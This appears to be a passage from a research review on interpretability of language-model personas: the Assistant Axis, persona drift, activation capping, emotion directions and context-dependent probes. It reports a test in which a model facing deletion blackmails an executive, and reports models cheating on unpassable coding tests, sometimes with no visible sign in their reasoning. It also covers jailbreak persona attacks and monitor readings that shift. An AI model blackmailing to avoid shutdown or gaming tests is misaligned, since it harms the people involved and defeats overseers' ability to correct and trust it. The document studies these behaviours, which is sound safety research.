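Fleeson could treat a trait as a distribution of states because he had measured the same people many times. Lu and colleagues similarly took repeated measurements of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded how far each model was from its default persona at every turn of long conversations.

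### From 275 roles to one axis

To find a direction that separates the Assistant persona from other characters, the researchers first listed 275 roles, such as editor, gamer, oracle and ghost, and had a Claude model write five system prompts for each. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work. Five prompts and 240 questions gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model labeled each answer by whether the model played the role fully, played it while still identifying as an AI, or did not play it. For each role with at least ten usable answers, the researchers averaged the activations at a middle layer into a role vector.

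They then used principal component analysis to find the main differences between the role vectors. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on. The activations have thousands of dimensions, but between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70 percent of the variance between roles.

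In all three models, roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were near one end of the first component, and ghost, bard and leviathan were near the other. The roles' scores on this component correlated at more than 0.92 between any two models. Later components were less similar across models.

To locate the default Assistant, the researchers asked the same 240 questions without assigning a role, either with no system prompt or with an instruction to behave normally. For each component, they placed the result on a scale from 0 to 1, with the two most extreme roles at the ends. On the first component, the default Assistant was near one extreme, 0.03 from the end. On the next nine, it was closer to the middle, between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end.

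Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as a difference between two averages:

Assistant Axis = mean(default activations) − mean(vectors of fully played roles)

At the middle layer, the difference of averages had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in every model. The paper recommends using the difference of averages for other models, because their first component may mean something else. The standard recipe for persona directions has the weakness of contrasting two acted states. The difference of averages avoids this because it compares acted states with the model's ordinary behaviour.

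The axis is easy to reproduce in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted it again from Qwen with only 30 roles and 50 questions, and their axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one.

Steering along the axis also changes behaviour. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked for its name, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When they steered it away from the Assistant end, it answered that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

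### Conversations that move a model

For the conversation experiment, another language model played the user. The researchers wrote five user personas for each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical talk about AI. One persona was a graduate student who struggles with perfectionism and uses a chatbot late at night, when her therapist isn't available. Each persona had 20 topics, which gave 100 conversations per domain, with up to 15 turns each. Three models played the user in separate runs, so that the results would not depend on a single one. The model under study had no system prompt.

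In coding and writing conversations, the models mostly stayed in the default Assistant's range. In therapy-like conversations and conversations about the model's own nature, they moved far towards the role-playing end. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift and found it in all three models with all three simulated users. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing conversations, probably because users asked for particular literary voices. Llama drifted most when the subject was AI subjectivity.

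Each point on these curves averages the conversations that lasted to that turn, so the later points come from fewer conversations, which may differ from the full 100. People checked that the transcripts read naturally, but no human users took part in the conversations.

The curves also don't show what causes the drift. The student might begin with a comment from her advisor and end with her fear of failure. If each message is more emotional than the last, a model that reacts only to the current message will move steadily away from its default. A model that tends to stay where the previous turn left it could produce the same curve.

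### Does the previous position matter?

Lu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a regression. They used a small embedding model to convert about 15,000 user messages per model into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then used these numbers to predict the position of the model's next answer. The R² (share of variance explained) was between 0.53 and 0.77. It was only 0.10 when they predicted the change from the model's previous answer instead. They concluded that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on its previous position, although they noted that the message depends on the conversation so far.

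A single message, on its own, accounts for more than half of the variance in position. Requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the models near the Assistant end. The models moved away from it when users disclosed emotional distress, pressed the model to reflect on itself, asked what its experience is like or demanded a particular literary voice. However, the regression pooled all four domains, so some of the explained variance may reflect whether the conversation was about coding or was therapy-like, which is usually just as clear from the previous message.

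The low figure is harder to interpret. Suppose that a model's position at each turn has four parts:

position = baseline + carry-over from the last turn + effect of the message + noise

In symbols, with carry-over measured from the baseline:

p_t = b + c(p_{t−1} − b) + m_t + e_t

Here b is the baseline, m_t is the effect of the latest message and e_t is noise. If c is 0, the model's previous position has no effect on its next one. If c is 0.5, half of its previous distance from the baseline remains before the latest message has its effect.

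A low R² for the change doesn't count against this kind of memory or show that messages have little effect. The change is the new position minus the old one, and the latest message contains limited information about the old position. The difference also includes the noise from both turns.

An example with invented inputs shows how much this matters. Let c be 0 and let position have a variance of 1, of which messages contribute 0.65 and noise 0.35. The R² for position is then 0.65, the middle of the reported range. Conversations stay on a subject, so let the effects of successive messages correlate at 0.5. Then:

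variance of the change = 2 × 0.65 × (1 − 0.5) + 2 × 0.35 = 1.35

covariance of the change with the latest message's effect = 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325

R² for the change = 0.325² / (0.65 × 1.35) ≈ 0.12

A model with no memory at all would therefore produce figures close to those that Lu and colleagues report. But so would a model with some memory. If the correlation between messages shrinks by the same factor with each further turn, both cases follow one formula:

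R² for the change = R² for position × (1 − q)² / (2 × (1 − a))

In this formula, q is the correlation between the effects of successive messages and a is the correlation between successive positions. In the memoryless example, q is 0.5 and a is 0.325. If carry-over is instead 0.3 and q is 0.7, with the R² for position still at 0.65, successive positions correlate at about 0.66 and the R² for the change is about 0.09. The reported 0.10 lies between the results for the two examples, so we can't tell from it whether a memoryless model or one with carry-over produced it.

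A better test would be to predict each position from both the latest message and the previous position. The weight on the previous position would estimate c. This estimate could still be wrong, because an embedding may miss something that persists through a conversation, such as a user's tone, and its effect would then be attributed to the previous position. Adding the earlier user messages to the regression would reduce this problem.

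An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could replay one conversation with the same user messages, holding the model near its default for the first ten turns and then removing the constraint. If the model's earlier positions influence its later ones, it would approach its position in the original conversation over several turns rather than jump there immediately.

Whether a model's position carries over from one message to the next affects what "drift" means. If each message pushes a model 4 units from its baseline and nothing carries over, the model is 4 units away after every message and does not drift. If half of its distance carries over, it is 4 units away after the first message, then 6, 7 and 7.5, and it approaches 8. Lu and colleagues describe the models as only loosely tethered to the Assistant persona. But if their reading of the regression is right, the tether is in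 one sense very strong, because a single neutral message would bring the model back to its baseline.

Even if a model has no memory between turns, its earlier answers can affect its later ones through the user's replies. A warm answer may encourage a user to reveal more, and the user's next message then pushes the model further. This loop matters for judging whether a user is at risk, whatever the value of c.

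### Later evidence on carry-over

The most direct evidence comes from the experiment in which Beckmann and Butlin edited Qwen's stored activations from its earlier turns but left the text unchanged. Besides asking the model who it was, they asked it 12 questions about its experience, AI morality and safety. A judge scored the answers from 0 for a typical Assistant to 9 for a persona that presents itself as conscious. The edit reduced the average from 5.5 to 2.1. Because the text was the same, the edited activations must have caused the difference. There was therefore some carry-over in this conversation, but we can't tell from one conversation how large it usually is.

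A model's earlier answers can also influence it through their text. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), researchers had models state their assumptions about a simulated user who was becoming delusional. The assumption that the user wanted emotional support or companionship grew steadily over the conversation, and such assumptions grew more when a model's earlier statements stayed in the conversation history.

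Carry-over may differ between models. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many simpler features. In Gemma-3-4B-IT, they found a feature that was active in 4.3 percent of ordinary Assistant samples but in 45 to 100 percent of role-play samples. It was also active more often than usual when a user expressed stress (23 percent) or anger (16 percent), and some of the answers became theatrical, with stage directions. In multi-turn conversations, Gemma switched into this mode immediately, while Llama-3.1-8B drifted into it. A model without carry-over would show Gemma's pattern, while Llama's drift suggests carry-over, unless the user's messages also grew more intense.

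*Model vs. User* (2026) found a similar contrast in the values that models express. The researchers steered each model towards one side of a trade-off between self-direction and security, and the user towards the other. In Qwen, the effect started strong, at 2.10 on the study's scale, but fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn and stayed there. An average over the whole conversation would have hidden this drop. In the smaller of two Llama models, the effect stayed between 0.55 and 0.83.

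Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, looked at coding, where the models tested by Lu and colleagues had stayed steady. They collected 57 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents, some thousands of steps long. At various points they copied the session, told the model to set the task aside and asked it a question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A judge scored from 0 to 3 how much the answer resembled that of a standard assistant. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless text of the same length.

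Of the 23 models given one long session, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after it than after the filler. A model that had denied having preferences might name Python as one. Across the full set of sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then declined slightly. Text from an unrelated session caused a shift of similar size. This looks more like a response to a kind of context than a drift that builds up turn by turn.

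The result qualifies the finding that coding keeps models steady, but doesn't contradict it. Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues judged its answers to personal questions afterwards. The size of the shift is also uncertain, because the average was positive according to some of the five judge models and negative according to others. The judges' rankings of models by size of shift were more consistent. Newer models also varied widely in a September 2026 extension, in which Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

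### Position and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether a model's position along the axis predicts what it will do next. In the first turn, the model played one of the 275 roles and answered one of ten harmless questions, which gave 2,750 openings. In the second, it received a harmful request, such as one asking how to run a ransomware attack. They tried 440 of these requests after every opening.

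The correlation between a model's position on the axis in the first turn and its rate of harmful answers in the second was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for about 15 to 27 percent of the variance between openings. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, but farther away the rate depended heavily on the role. The angel and demon roles were at a similar distance from the Assistant, yet the demon gave harmful answers more often, because the axis measures how far a model has moved from its default but not which role it has taken on.

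Role prompts, rather than natural drift, produced these positions. The instruction to play a demon was still in the conversation when the harmful request arrived, and it could have affected both the position and the answer. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a model that drifted to the same position in a therapy-like conversation would be equally likely to help with ransomware.

### Activation capping

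To keep models near the default persona, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which sets a minimum position along the axis:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the minimum position. If τ is 3 and the position is 2, the bracket is −1, and the formula adds one unit of v, which raises the position to 3. If the position is 5, the bracket is 0 and the activation doesn't change. Ordinary steering would push the activation in both cases.

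The researchers had to cap several layers at once to see useful effects, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. They tested the method on 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts that try to get harmful answers by giving the model a persona that would comply. The best settings cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 percent, while scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same. Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a summary for general readers, gives the reduction as roughly 50 percent.

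The researchers also replayed conversations that had gone wrong. In one, Qwen had come to encourage a user who believed he was awakening an AI, even after he mentioned that his family was worried. With capping, Qwen answered the same user messages more cautiously and did not encourage the belief.

The best minimum for capping was close to the average position of default Assistant answers, so many ordinary answers must fall below it and receive a small push. Anthropic, however, describes capping as a light-touch method that acts only when activations leave their normal range.

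A model's normal position on the axis also depends on the language. Yoo and colleagues compared Qwen's default state in 31 languages with the minimum set in English, and only English lay above it. Enforcing that minimum would therefore change the model's ordinary answers in the other 30 languages, especially those with the least text on the web. This may be partly because the axis itself differs between languages. The Swahili axis had a cosine similarity of only 0.378 with the English one, although two separate Swahili extractions had a similarity of 0.886 with each other.

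Capping can also fail to correct changes in behaviour that don't lie along the capped axis. After a coding session altered models' assistant-like answers, Ding and colleagues could not restore them by steering along one axis. A single text reminder of about 78 tokens restored them in nearly all the models they tested.

### A position that has to be held in place

A model that engineers cap to hold it near the Assistant persona still has the tendency to leave that persona when a user is distressed. The cap only keeps the tendency from showing, much as foam packing keeps a glass from breaking when someone drops the box but leaves the glass fragile. The need for a cap may make it seem wrong to call the Assistant persona a disposition. The model and cap together are steadier, though, and that combination may be what matters to someone who uses only the capped version.

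A model that needs a cap can still have a stable character without one. In the carry-over model, the position p changes at every turn, but the baseline, the effect of each kind of message and the amount of carry-over depend on the weights, which stay fixed. A model that reliably stays near its default for a coding question and moves away from it for a question about its inner life has something like one of Mischel's if-then profiles. But it lacks the broad trait that the word "Assistant" suggests, a character that it keeps whatever the user says.

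Such a profile tells us more about a particular model if other models have different ones. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. When a model debated a copy of itself, its answers ended in a region characteristic of that model across topics. When two different models debated, they pulled each other away from these regions. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved its partners a good deal and moved little itself, while GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily. The study compared the meaning and style of the text, not internal activations, but it suggests that models differ lastingly in how easily a partner moves them.

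The carry-over equation assumes that every model has a single baseline that it returns to when the pressure stops. Beckmann and Butlin consider whether activation space contains several basins, regions that a model tends to enter and is then hard to move out of. They cite a study in which models that had taken on an "evil" persona during a conversation were difficult to steer back. If there are several basins, a model could be in different places when asked the same neutral question, depending on what happened earlier, and no single baseline would describe it.

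In one conversation from the study by Lu and colleagues, a jailbreak told Qwen to play a broker of illegal insider information, and its position on the axis fell at once. Questions about the character's background kept it low, but requests for ordinary explanations raised it, and enough of these brought it back into the Assistant's range without any capping. The next harmful request was for a fake passport. Qwen had consistently complied with such requests earlier in the conversation, but now it refused in half of the repeated runs, so its behaviour had recovered less fully than its position.

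## Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5: a search for a lasting inner state

Someone who gets terrible news usually stays sad for hours, even while answering a cheerful email. Qwen's incomplete recovery from its role as a criminal broker suggests that a model may also keep something from earlier in a conversation that a measurement along one axis misses. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotions that last in this way in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. Emotions suit this search because in people they typically last longer than a sentence but not as long as a character trait.

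### 171 emotions and 205,200 stories

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey fear, for example, through details like trembling hands.

The researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then subtracted the average across all emotions from each emotion's average to get its direction. The readings sometimes reflected things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers found the main directions in which activations vary across emotionless dialogues and removed these components from every emotion direction. They took most readings at a layer about two-thirds of the way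 through the model.

The readings respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one prompt, a user says he feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the dose changed from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the reading for "terrified" rose in the later layers, although only one digit was different and the user sounded happy.

### What the directions do to behaviour

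Sofroniew and colleagues first tested whether the directions affect what the model says it prefers. They had it choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64 and turned the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Activities with higher "blissful" readings tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those with higher "hostile" readings tended to score lower (r = −0.74). Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read an activity's description raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

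They then used a test in which the model, working as a company's email assistant, learns that it will be wiped within minutes and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22 percent of trials. Steering it towards "desperate" with a vector one twentieth as long as a typical activation raised the rate to 72 percent, and steering it equally strongly towards "calm" reduced the rate to 0. The researchers used an earlier version of the model because the released one recognised the test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

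Steering had a similar effect on coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated in about 5 percent of trials when the researchers steered it strongly away from "desperate", and in about 70 percent when they steered it strongly towards "desperate". In one example, the steered model cheated while its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation, so a reader of the text alone would have missed the cause.

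Sofroniew and colleagues have good evidence that these directions affect behaviour. But they steered the model throughout the blackmail test, giving it a constant desperation that it may never have without steering. In an ordinary coding transcript, the "desperate" reading rose as attempts failed and fell once a cheating solution passed the tests. The steering results show what a lasting emotion would do, but they don't establish whether the model has one.

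### Whose emotion, and at which token?

When a user is sad and the reply is sympathetic, a high "sad" reading could reflect the user's emotion or the Assistant's. The researchers therefore wrote eight prompts in which the two emotions should differ. In one, a user has put all his retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. The researchers took one reading at the punctuation mark that ends the user's message and another at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins.

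The two sets of readings correlated at only 0.11. The "loving" reading rose at the colon in all eight cases, whatever the user had expressed. The researchers also had the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over them. These averages correlated at 0.87 with the readings at the colon and at 0.59 with those at the end of the user's message. The model has apparently prepared much of the reply's emotional tone by the colon.

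If all three correlations came from one set of readings, they would barely be compatible. Given 0.11 and 0.87, the largest possible value for the third is:

0.11 × 0.87 + √(1 − 0.11²) × √(1 − 0.87²) ≈ 0.59

It would reach this value only if the other two readings determined the reply's emotion exactly. The figures may therefore come from different sets of emotions, so it is safer not to combine them. The researchers also chose prompts to make the two speakers' emotions differ, so 0.11 is not an estimate for ordinary conversations, where an excited user often gets an excited reply.

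Sofroniew and colleagues call the readings local, meaning that they follow the emotion relevant to the words coming next. The readings can still depend on more than the current word. In another pair of prompts, a user says that married life has been "really good" or "really hard" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. During the party description, the "happy" readings for the two prompts were nearly the same in the early layers but differed slightly in the later layers. The difference became large again at the colon, where the model had to prepare either congratulations or a more careful reply.

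The directions also aren't specific to any one character. In dialogues where each speaker was randomly assigned an emotion, the researchers found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly at right angles to it, for the other speaker's. The same two sets worked for the user and the Assistant, and for characters called Person 1 and Person 2. A high "sad" reading during the Assistant's turn therefore reflects the Assistant's emotion only because the Assistant is the current speaker. The researchers found no direction that represents only the Assistant's emotions, though they could not rule one out.

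### A probe for an emotion that nobody expresses

These directions came from stories in which the emotion shows, so they could easily miss one that a character keeps to herself. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore tried to train a probe that would detect a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not the speaker was expressing it. They prepared texts with 15 emotions under five conditions. In each text, an opening passage described how a character felt, and the character then spoke or wrote. The probe was a logistic regression, a simple classifier that weights the activations to choose among the 15 emotions. The researchers tested it on the tenth of the data that they had held back:

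| Condition | What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally expressed | Speaks in a way that fits the emotion | 0.713 |
| Hidden | Feels one emotion and displays another | 0.760 |
| Unexpressed, neutral topic | Chats about an unrelated everyday subject | 0.386 |
| Unexpressed, story writing | Tells a story whose characters feel something else | 0.760 |
| Unexpressed, discussing others | Talks about another person's different emotion | 0.826 |

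Random guessing would be right 1 time in 15 (0.067), and the probe did nearly six times better than that even in the hardest condition. Taken alone, these results seem to show a lasting inner emotion.

The researchers distrusted the probe's high accuracy on held-out texts, so they ran the probe over a large collection of natural documents. Readings were very low overall, and even the passages with the highest readings had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of its training texts. The held-out texts were made with the same prompts and shared those quirks, so high accuracy on them didn't rule this out.

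The accuracies give some reason for doubt. A probe for emotion should be most accurate when the character expresses the emotion, but this one was more accurate in three of the four conditions where the character doesn't. In those three, a language model wrote the opening passage and the character's words together, so the words could contain traces of the emotion despite instructions to hide it. In the neutral-topic condition, the researchers attached a new opening to existing dialogues, so the words had no such traces, and accuracy fell to 0.386. The remaining accuracy must come largely from the opening passage, which the model can still attend to while it reads the dialogue. This shows that some information about the stated emotion reaches the later tokens, at least in texts with this format.

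Messy top passages alone would be weak grounds for rejecting a probe. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the story-based extraction on Gemma 2 27B before post-training. For 90 of the 171 directions, the token with the highest reading in a large collection of documents was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the", but the surrounding passages generally had the right emotion. Every direction also gave clearly higher readings on its own stories than on ordinary text, by a median of about two standard deviations. The probe for persistent emotion failed both easier tests, since its top passages were not emotional and its readings were low.

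A related experiment looked for representations of emotions that a character feels but hides. The researchers computed directions from dialogues in which, for example, a worker who has been passed over for promotion is privately desperate but talks calmly to a colleague. These directions responded to remarks like "I am not angry" in situations where anger would be natural. When the researchers steered along the direction for fear, a man whom a creditor had threatened to kill said he wasn't afraid of anything. Steering along these directions had little or no effect on blackmail, although a direction for inner anger might have been expected to increase it. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore interpret the directions as representing the deflection of an emotion rather than the emotion a character privately feels.

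### Looking back instead of staying sad

A model can act on an emotion later without keeping it active in between. At each layer, the attention step gives every token a key, which helps later tokens find it, and a value, which holds the information they can take from it. The model stores both for the rest of the conversation. A later token can use them to recover that a character is grieving, even if the tokens in between carry no trace of the grief.

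Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that if a lasting emotion exists, the model may store it in this way, or in a nonlinear form that their probe could not read. One of their experiments fits the first possibility. They wrote 16 texts in which two people have different emotions and a later sentence refers back to each of them. At a word such as "her", the reading for that person's emotion was low in the early layers and rose in later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model seems to retrieve a person's emotion when the text mentions that person again.

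Researchers have worked out this kind of retrieval in more detail for beliefs. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one of them believes a container holds. Suppose the correct answer is coffee, the second drink mentioned. The researchers also ran the model on a story with different drinks, in which the answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. They then copied activations at the last token of the prompt from the tea story into the coffee story.

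When they copied activations from after layer 56, the model answered tea, so those activations already contained the answer. When they copied them from between layers 34 and 52, it answered beer, which was the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer for both stories. At those layers, the last token held a pointer to the place where the drink was mentioned, and the model used it to retrieve whichever drink was there. The drink did not have to be present at every token in between.

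No one has yet traced an emotion through the same steps, so this supports the explanation only by analogy. Beckmann and Butlin's experiment is closer evidence, because editing Qwen's stored activations changed how the model described itself while the text stayed the same. However, they edited along the direction for the default persona, not an emotion.

If the model retrieves emotions as needed, a low reading doesn't show that an earlier emotion has stopped mattering. A monitor could detect no desperation during 20 lines of routine code, then detect it again at the next failed test. Calling this one lasting emotion or many short ones is partly a choice of words, and Sofroniew and colleagues leave open whether the distinction matters. Either way, the stored keys and values last only as long as the conversation, so they could give a model something like a mood but not a disposition.

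### How post-training moved the averages

For evidence of something that does carry over between conversations, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the model before and after post-training. They gave both versions the same neutral and emotionally challenging prompts and measured the cosine similarity between the activations at the colon and each emotion direction. These are some of the averages over all the prompts:

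| Emotion | Before post-training | After post-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.0136 | 0.0267 | +0.0403 |
| Gloomy | 0.0023 | 0.0329 | +0.0307 |
| Reflective | −0.0038 | 0.0261 | +0.0299 |
| Calm | 0.0068 | 0.0108 | +0.0040 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.0058 | −0.0214 | −0.0272 |
| Playful | −0.0024 | −0.0304 | −0.0279 |
| Spiteful | −0.0055 | −0.0359 | −0.0304 |

After post-training, the 171 averages ranged only from −0.0441, for "impatient", to 0.0495, for "empathetic". The change in "brooding" was small in absolute terms but equal to more than two-fifths of that range. In general, readings rose for subdued and inward emotions and fell for exuberant and hostile ones.

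Each of these readings is momentary, and the next prompt may produce a very different one. Their average is trait-like in Fleeson's sense because it describes the centre of a distribution of states. Post-training changed the weights, which shifts the readings in every new conversation, so nothing has to stay active between conversations.

A few unusual prompts could also move an average, so the researchers calculated each emotion's change separately for neutral and challenging prompts. The two sets of changes correlated at 0.90, which means post-training had shifted the emotions in much the same pattern in both, though somewhat more strongly for challenging prompts. This resembles a difference in general level more than an if-then profile.

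For a fixed prompt, the reading at the colon is the same every time, because the model has not yet picked any words at random, whereas people's readings vary even when the same situation recurs. All the variation in these data therefore comes from differences between prompts, and the average depends on which prompts the researchers chose. They wrote the prompts to be relevant to AI assistants, with questions about topics like the model's own replacement, so the averages may differ from those in everyday use.

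The comparison also assumes that each direction means the same thing before and after post-training, because the researchers used one set of directions for both versions. Hollowell argues that his results support this assumption, since the emotions in Gemma before post-training were arranged similarly to Claude's. The main dimension along which emotions differed correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.72 in Gemma, compared with 0.81 in Claude. But a similar arrangement doesn't show that the directions stayed in place. In Claude, the directions for the current speaker and those for the other speaker are arranged in much the same way, yet the two sets lie nearly at right angles to each other. Testing the assumption would require extracting the directions separately from both versions of one model and comparing them.

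The choice of layer could also matter. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Vectors in Open-Source LLMs*, found the same pleasant-to-unpleasant dimension in two open models. In one, Gemma-4-E4B-it, the dimension was strong in the early layers and collapsed towards the later ones, so readings taken two-thirds of the way through the layers might miss it.

### Persona readings within one chain of reasoning

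Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, followed readings over a much shorter period, the time a model takes to reason through one question. They used the standard method to extract directions for eight roles in problem solving, including an interpreter who restates the problem, an explorer who tries out ideas, a monitor who tracks progress and an arbiter who commits to an answer. They then measured four open models' positions along all eight directions at every token as the models answered multiple-choice questions. They call the resulting curves a polylogue, and stress that the term doesn't imply separate voices inside the model.

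On average, the interpreter reading was highest at the start and the arbiter reading at the end, with explorer and solver active in between. Averaging over the whole answer would hide this sequence. The sequence recurs across questions, so momentary states can follow a stable pattern.

It is less clear that the readings measure the roles. Another language model labelled each paragraph with the role its text expressed, and the researchers checked how high that role ranked among the eight readings. A role ranked first scored 1, second 1/2, third 1/3, and so on. The four models averaged between 0.35 and 0.54, compared with 0.34 for a random order. Ranking the roles by how common they were did better than the readings in two of the four models.

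The readings also helped predict whether the final answer would be correct. In one model, a high monitor reading at the end predicted a wrong answer, as if the model had stopped while its answer was still uncertain. But readings along eight random directions predicted correctness about as well, so the useful information may have little to do with the roles.

Finally, the researchers steered each model towards or away from particular roles in particular paragraphs, following the patterns that had predicted correct answers. Accuracy rose by 0.8, 2.2 and 4.4 percentage points in three models. Each model was tested on 504 questions, so the smallest gain is about four more correct answers. In the fourth model, Phi-4-reasoning, accuracy fell from 53.0 to 38.5 percent.

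## Directions measured again in a changed context

When Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude before and after post-training, they had to assume that each emotion direction kept its meaning. Comparing readings from two points in one conversation requires a similar assumption. By turn 20, the context contains far more text than at turn 1, and this text could change the trait, how the direction relates to the trait, or both.

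A simple equation separates these possibilities. In any one context:

reading = offset + slope × trait + noise

If two contexts have the same offset and slope, a higher reading means more of the trait, apart from noise. If only the offset differs, researchers can compare readings within each context but not between them. A slope of zero makes the readings useless, and with a negative slope a higher reading means less of the trait. Psychologists who compare test scores between groups need the offset and slope to match, a property they call measurement invariance. To check for it, researchers need a measure of the trait other than the direction.

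### A factuality direction on opposite day

Factual questions provide such a measure, because researchers know the right answers. Lampinen and colleagues used yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They gave Gemma 3 27B each question twice, once with "Yes" filled in as its answer and once with "No", and recorded the activations at that word. They then fit a logistic regression to these activations to find a factuality direction, and found an ethics direction in the same way.

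To summarise how well a direction separates right answers from wrong ones, they calculated a margin:

margin = sum over all questions of (score of right answer − score of wrong answer)

In an invented example with two questions, the right answers score 3 and 2 and the wrong answers score −2 and −1, so the margin is 5 + 3 = 8. Later in the conversation, the right answers score −1 and 1 and the wrong answers score 2 and 0. The margin is now −3 + 1 = −2, so the wrong answers score higher overall, although the right answer to the second question still scores higher than the wrong one.

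Adding the same number to every score would leave the margin unchanged, so the margin depends on the slope but not the offset. A monitor with a fixed threshold needs both to stay the same. In one of the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied, the scores of all answers moved somewhat towards the non-factual side, which would make such a monitor flag more true answers.

Telling Gemma that it was opposite day greatly reduced the margin. Adding two examples of reversed answers made the margin negative for both ethics and factuality. Qwen3 14B showed the same pattern with more noise.

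Gemma's own answers also changed. Its accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0 to 11.8 percent, so it was mostly giving opposite-day answers. The direction may therefore have measured whether an answer was the expected one, which is normally the true one. To address this, the researchers fitted a new direction to ordinary and opposite-day questions together, so that it had to separate true from false in both.

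### Conversations, arguments and stories

Lampinen and colleagues then tested the new direction in longer conversations. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had written neither conversation, but the researchers presented the text as if it had. These are the percentages of questions that Gemma answered correctly:

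| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not reported | 0 |

Similarly, the margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's subject. At the same moment, the direction had a positive slope for one set of questions and a negative slope for another. Reversing the sign of every reading after a certain turn would therefore not fix the measure, because it would make the readings for general facts wrong.

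The change was similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. The researchers also added an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the user revealed that the conversation had been an evaluation and the model criticised its earlier answers. This moved the margin for chakra questions partway back, but it stayed below zero.

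Fiction had a weaker effect. After the model wrote a story about a civilisation inside the sun, readings for questions on that subject hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model also named Gemma had somewhat more effect, but still much less than the conversations. The role that the text gives the model seems to matter most, which is how Lampinen and colleagues interpret the results. Model size also mattered. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma changed similarly but less, and the 4-billion one changed little, perhaps because it uses context less.

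In a separate test, the researchers steered Gemma just before it answered, along a direction that normally makes it say "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it say "no" more often to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, steering had much the same effect on the related questions as it did without any conversation. Testing a steering method in one long conversation therefore doesn't show that it will work in another. The margins were measured along the factuality direction, but this test used a different one, so it can't show whether the factuality direction causes the model's answers.

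### From facts to character

These experiments show that a linear direction can reverse, but they covered few conversations and no character traits. There is also reason to expect persona directions to behave differently. A factuality reading should stay the same when a model takes on a role, since the role doesn't change the facts, but a persona reading should change with the role. For example, a sycophancy reading should change if the model starts to play a flatterer.

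Factuality readings don't always change to match the role, either. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models the personas of historical figures, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B. They compared statements now known to be false that the figure would have believed with ones the figure would have rejected. Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that a luminiferous ether carries light, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Fine-tuning the model to speak as a figure changed what it said, but a truth probe (a classifier trained on true and false statements) still scored the figure's false beliefs well below true ones, and only somewhat above the false claims the figure would have rejected.

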